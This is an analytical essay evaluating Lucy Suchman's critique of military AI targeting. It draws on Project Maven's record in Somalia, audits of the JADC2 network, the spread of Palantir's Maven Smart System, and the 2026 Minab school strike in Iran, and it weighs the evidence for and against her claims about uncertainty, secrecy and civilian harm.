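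An error of category is different, because the watchers may see a person accurately and still misclassify them. Many cases combine both errors. In Kunar province in May 2011, American soldiers mistook girls cutting grass for armed men and attacked, killing one girl and wounding four. The girls were carrying sickles and had taken off their headscarves to hold the grass. Image recognition might have identified a sickle. But fighters had attacked the soldiers every day of the previous week, and the soldiers expected another attack. A program that gave weight to that history would also have been more likely to classify the girls as a threat.

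*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in October 2019. Project Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat was telling the truth, the software's correct detection of the vehicle led to the deaths of two civilians.

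If there is a moral duty to reduce misidentification, it extends to every method that might work, including some that need no AI. From 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan studied its mistakes and changed its orders on airstrikes and checkpoints. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year, and CNA's earlier paper found no apparent harm to the missions. Pursuing a hypothesis also requires keeping the records that could refute it. Yet Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used AI.

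Work's side still has a reasonable case for trying such tools. An article in Lawfare, written after the American strike on an Iranian school in February 2026, argues that the military already has the means to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, and that the fault lies in how the Pentagon selects targets. Lewis and Ilachinski are also hopeful about the technology, but they see no military seeking equipment because it would help protect civilians.

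### Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to a field test comes from Somalia, where Maven's software arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Shabibi, working with Airwars and The Intercept, compared the two years before its arrival with the two years after.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
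| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for roughly 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19 or so. The rate is based on few events. If one of the earlier strikes had killed ten more people, the earlier rate would have been 0.55, slightly above the later one.

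Shabibi's comparison probably also includes some weaker reports. Its two minimums total 104 deaths in four years, whereas Airwars gives a minimum of 91 since 2007 when it counts only reports it grades as fair or that the military has confirmed.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-level commanders approve strikes. Around the same time, the military came to rely more on private contractors. These changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the share that went wrong, even without Maven. Maven could also have increased the number, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster.

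According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Shabibi cites, the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. Poor accuracy could mean that the software misled its users, or that they seldom relied on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), the version that Airwars published, also quotes Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, calling Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

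Palantir, which stepped in after Google left the project in 2018, told the reporters that its technology was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". This describes the technology's purpose but does not address the Somali figures. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and the data do not support a stronger conclusion. The software may have increased the harm, made no difference, or prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused others. To find out, researchers would need to know which strikes used it, and the Pentagon rarely discloses that.

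### Journalism as another way of knowing

Suchman's alternative to the military's picture of war is investigative journalism and other research on the ground. She praises the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose drone project began soon after Ahmad's 2011 critique, for its database of strikes and their effects. An obvious objection is that these reporters want objective facts too. A journalist who asks how many people died in a village, and who they were, assumes that the answer doesn't depend on who is asking, which is the same assumption Suchman criticises the military for making.

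Her best answer is that deaths remain a matter of fact even when knowledge is situated, but investigators must be open about where their information comes from and what they could not see from there. Airwars does this by publishing ranges. It estimates that American strikes in seven conflict zones killed between 22,679 and 48,308 civilians in the twenty years after September 2001, and explains that the gap reflects how much remains unknown. Its Somali records include 90 named victims. Relatives and neighbours can also explain what a drone's camera cannot show, such as whether a man farmed for a living and why he was on the road that night.

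But people on the ground have their own reasons to misreport. A family may deny, or be afraid to admit, that a son had joined the militants. Independent counts also differ widely. Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) cites the think tank New America's estimate of 6 to 31 civilian deaths in Somalia during all of Trump's first term, while Airwars' minimum for just two years of that term is 79. Monitors also still have to sort the dead into civilians and militants, a distinction that Suchman says no one can draw cleanly.

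Her answer also makes reform look more possible than her conclusion allows. If investigators can improve an account by checking it against those of people in other positions, a military could open its own counts to the same checks. This has happened to some extent. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon accepted in 2026 that two strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians, after Airwars had documented the campaign strike by strike.

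Under Suchman's proposal to presume everyone killed in a strike innocent, some fighters would be wrongly counted as civilians. But the government that chose the target usually holds the intelligence about it, and her rule would give it a reason to produce that evidence and correct the record. When a dead farmer is listed as a combatant, only his family and any reporters they can reach have a reason to correct the error.

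## Connecting every sensor and weapon

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) was the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the armed services, so that any unit that spotted a target could pass it to the unit best placed to hit it. In an example from Stars and Stripes (2025), a Navy ship or an Air Force jet detects an enemy target, sends the data off for rapid analysis and triggers a strike by ground forces. The Pentagon has since added allied forces to the plan and renamed it Combined JADC2, or CJADC2. The plan's record is directly relevant to Suchman's fourth premise, that more data and connections add complexity without ending uncertainty.

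### The plan in 2021

When Suchman was writing, nobody could say exactly what JADC2 would consist of. Vice Admiral Jeffrey Trussler said in April 2021 that the services had to link their systems "like we never have" to decide fast enough. He imagined software that would combine information about a particular target and every available weapon, and help a commander match the two. But he said of the strategy, "We're still working to define it," and warned that publishing it might raise more questions than it answered.

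The services had long competed for money, and they bought equipment from many manufacturers whose data were incompatible. General Mark Milley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called for common standards so that data from one company's vehicles and weapons could reach everyone else. The Pentagon also planned for the services to share a cloud, and in October 2019 it awarded Microsoft a contract for it worth up to $10 billion. But Amazon sued, court rulings interrupted the work, and the services went back to arranging their own storage.

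Suchman also read the questions that companies sent to the Joint AI Center about a 2021 contract to prepare data for AI. The companies asked what kind of data they would handle, how much there was and where it would come from. The Center replied that this level of detail was not available yet. For Suchman, the exchange shows how little anyone had settled about where training data would come from, or whether data from one place would be valid in another. But the contract was a basic ordering agreement, which sets general terms and leaves the particulars to later orders, so the exchange is weaker evidence than it looks.

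Suchman's point about the trials is stronger. The Army's Project Convergence and Northern Command's Global Information Dominance Experiment were exercises that tested parts of the network on targets the organisers had chosen beforehand. Such trials can measure how quickly a target's position travels from a sensor to a gun, but not whether the network would pick the right target in a real town.

### What the auditors found

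Suchman expected these problems to continue beyond the early stages. She compared JADC2 to a global pandemic warning system that its own experts imagined as seamless but was in practice patchy and "often more virtual than real".

Later audits largely support her description. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Pentagon had published a strategy with broad goals but had still not defined which existing systems would take part or what new ones it needed. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that the services, six years into the effort, were pursuing projects "largely in isolation and without clear goals". It warned that this would probably deliver results slowly and inefficiently, "if at all".

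Unlike Suchman, however, GAO blames poor management and recommends a common framework to guide the work and track its progress. A badly run project can still be feasible, so the audits do not show that the goal is unachievable. GAO also describes a more modest goal than the trade press did in 2021, since CJADC2 is meant to connect "selected U.S. assets" rather than everything on the battlefield. Some pieces already exist. Indo-Pacific Command, which covers the region around China, has a prototype called the Joint Fires Network that gives different services and allies a shared picture of targets.

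### The Maven Smart System

While the services worked separately on CJADC2, a commercial product, Palantir's Maven Smart System, spread through all of them. It combines data streams and intelligence from many sources and speeds up target selection. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by late September. The war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, began between those dates. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the system a program of record, meaning a permanent program with established funding, by the end of the fiscal year in September.

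Officials say Maven has made targeting faster. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and called the result "magic on the battlefield". EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which reported that work on lists of proposed targets now takes minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

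Maven has also simplified some of the military's work. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the AI chief's estimate that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" military data-analysis systems. This counts against Suchman's prediction, in her fourth premise, that the Pentagon will keep piling tools on top of one another. An officer who once had to compare several screens, each with its own gaps and delays, is better off with one.

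Other remarks by the same officials fit her premise well. James Mazol, a senior research official, told Harper's conference audience that computing power had become one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because it cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. He wants Congress to pay for government-owned centres under a program called "AI Arsenal". Stanley said the department was good at using AI in combat but not at "understanding the entire data architecture". He now wants to add logistics and supply chains, starting before the government receives the goods. Suchman's article describes this sequence, in which each system creates a need for the next. But expansion alone is not a sign of failure, since a telephone network also needs more exchanges as more people use it.

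The numbers of users and targets don't show how often Maven's users are right. People may adopt a system because it helps them, because their colleagues use it or because a deputy secretary has ordered it. The 13,000 targets measure output, as the Air Force's truck counts did in Laos, and Harper doesn't say how many turned out to be what the planners thought they were. Maven's wide use does show that such a network can be built and can be useful to commanders, but this is compatible with Suchman's claim that it cannot give them complete knowledge.

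### The strike on the school in Minab

An American strike on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, greatly weakened the argument that speed and accuracy had improved together. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). It was once inside the compound, but Amnesty International studied satellite images and found that a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016.

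Counts of the dead differ. The prosecutor in Minab put the toll at 156, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and attributed the deaths to two cruise missiles. Iranian officials put the toll at more than 175, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). American senators noted that this last figure would make the strike the US military's worst incident of civilian harm since 1991, when it mistakenly bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 people.

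The Pentagon has investigated the strike, but by late October it had neither published its findings nor announced when it would. Anything known about them comes from officials who spoke to reporters. Bloomberg's sources said that military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, and that Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American coverage, commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. The summary also says that American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database.

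Some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, which it linked to staff cuts and changes to their role.

Officials have publicly disagreed about the basic facts. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) reported in March that the military had traced the deaths to a "targeting error", but President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base, a description that is hard to reconcile with the wall.

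Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, writes that the UN mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident. He says the mission concluded that the United States had intentionally targeted the building. Those who chose the building may still not have known it was a school, as the reports of old records suggest. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though press accounts differ on which one. Anzalone quotes a finding of an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes a finding of a deliberate attack on a civilian object.

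How much Maven contributed to the mistake is also disputed. Bloomberg described the software as informing a human decision, and did not report that it had ordered or carried out the attack. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that officials told CNN senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets, for the sake of "expediency". If the officials are right, the mistake could have happened without any AI, though the software may have made it easier by producing a list of targets so quickly.

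### Whether better links would have saved it

Supporters of CJADC2 can reasonably treat Minab as an argument for their program. Somebody in American intelligence had recorded seven years earlier that the building was a school. If the two databases had been linked, software could have compared the entries and alerted an analyst, who could have settled the question with a commercial satellite picture. This case is awkward for Suchman because it involves little of the ambiguity she emphasises. Observers may disagree about whether a man at a stolen fuel truck counts as a fighter, but a building full of pupils is clearly a school, and the children were civilians whichever side of the wall they were on.

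The other reading is that a link would have delivered the note without making anyone act on it. Somebody still has to decide which record to trust when two conflict, and whether to delay a strike until someone has checked. If CNN's sources are right, commanders went ahead despite a general warning that their intelligence was old. The confusion over Maven is more specific evidence. Some users reportedly thought the software was checking the data, but its maker says that was never the company's job, so no one may have been assigned to check. Suchman cites the legal scholar Fleur Johns, who argues that people who look behind a list and the algorithm that processes it tend to find only more data and more analysis. At Minab, the new target list relied on an old database entry.

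The military probably had enough staff to check its targets. It struck 13,000 in 38 days, which is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. Spending a full hour re-examining each one would have taken about 43 analysts a day working eight-hour shifts. Planners could have checked many fixed sites before the war began. Harder cases would take longer than an hour, and analysts with the right training may be scarce. But a military with 100,000 people using Maven could probably have found them if someone had decided that checking was worth the staff and the delay. The speed of the campaign therefore does not explain why nobody caught the error.

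The two readings are compatible, and together they suggest a narrower version of the fourth premise. A single connection might well have prevented this mistake, so more connections can sometimes reduce uncertainty. But the connection would have helped only if there had also been a rule to stop a strike when records conflict, and people with the time and authority to apply it. Minab is not enough to establish whether Maven makes such errors more or less common overall. The 1991 shelter bombing happened long before Maven, and no one has published a rate of mistaken strikes for the Iran campaign to compare with that of an earlier war.

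### Whether the pursuit of control makes enemies

Suchman's fifth premise is more ambitious because it concerns the causes of war. In her conclusion, she argues that the attempt to control the whole field of conflict is itself "the source" of the continuing destructiveness of American interventions and of renewed hostility. Her argument has four steps: precise weapons make leaders readier to use force, some strikes kill the wrong people, those deaths create enemies, and the existence of these enemies is used to justify more surveillance.

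For the first step, Suchman relies on Idrees Ahmad, who argued that the myth of precision makes military solutions attractive to politicians and keeps citizens at a distance from the wars fought in their names. This is plausible and consistent with the increase in strikes in Somalia after Maven arrived, although looser rules may explain that increase. The second step has the best support, from Kunduz and the investigations of drone strikes. For the third step, the creation of enemies, she mainly cites Masco's claim that covert action and drone strikes provoke a backlash. She gives no figures in her main text on recruitment or revenge attacks, and does not compare places American forces bombed with similar places they did not. Without such evidence, it is hard to know whether strikes create more fighters than they remove, or whether the answer varies between wars.

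The war with Iran offers some support for the last step. Mazol linked the doubling of Maven's users to the start of the war, and the Pentagon is now asking for new data centres and for software to prepare for longer conflicts. War is increasing investment in these systems, but that does not show that the systems caused the war. Hostility between the United States and Iran is decades older than Maven, and governments have reasons for fighting that have little to do with sensors. Calling the pursuit of control "the source" is therefore too strong, though it could still be one cause among several.

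Minab is strong evidence for Suchman's claim about secrecy, which is part of the same premise. Some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to 凤凰网, but the government has never publicly accepted responsibility. CNN's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the investigation, and that by early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. One source connected the delay to an assessment of the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. That assessment had contradicted the President's claim of total success, and the general whose agency wrote it lost his job.

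This secrecy also worked against the military's aims. The same sources complained that commanders still launching strikes could not see interviews that might have helped them, and that the Pentagon had begun to restrict basic planning details that the services used to share. Suchman writes mostly about governments keeping the public ignorant, but here the government apparently also kept its own officers ignorant while spending heavily on software to connect them.

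### From limited knowledge to demilitarization

The limits of knowledge do not by themselves justify Suchman's call for demilitarization, since a government could respond to them with stricter rules, such as a ban on striking any site that has not been checked recently. Uncertainty also makes disarmament risky. A government unsure of what its own cameras show would also be unsure of a rival's intentions, and might keep its forces for that reason.

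An advocate of deterrence would add that armed forces prevent wars by making the likely losses from an attack too heavy to risk. Deterrence does not require omniscience. To deter an invasion by sea, a defender must be able to find and sink enough of the ships, and the attacker must believe that it can. A network that did this moderately well could prevent a war without anyone ever using it, and there would be no deaths for journalists to count. Suchman's method, which starts from the sites of actual strikes, would tend to miss this benefit.

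Suchman's side can answer that a network meant to find and destroy a rival's forces within minutes may frighten the rival into building its own, or into striking first in a crisis before it loses the chance, though this claim also needs evidence. The AI commission itself expected these weapons to reduce some decisions to seconds, which would leave little time to discover that an alarm was false. Neither Suchman's article nor the officials' count of targets can show whether such a network deters rivals more than it provokes them, because that depends on the rival, the weapons and the crisis.

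Another objection concerns her choice of cases. Pakistan and Kunduz belong to campaigns against insurgents, but a National Defense University report (2024) by twelve senior officers and officials describes the aim of CJADC2 as a sustained campaign alongside allies against "any fully committed peer adversary". A destroyer or a column of tanks is much easier to identify than a farmer who may also be a fighter, so her third premise, that the data do not show who is an enemy, has less force in such a war.

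Minab weakens this objection, because the strike happened in a war between states, against a fixed building and with no insurgents involved. Such wars also reach into towns, where barracks, ports and headquarters stand beside homes and schools. A major power could also jam radio links, attack satellites and data centres, and feed false information into the network, whereas North Vietnam could only hunt for sensors in the jungle and play recordings of trucks at them. Suchman similarly argues that the military buys cloud storage for security and then has to defend it as a new weak spot. Even if targets were easier to recognise in a war against an equal, commanders might find it harder to trust the network's reports.
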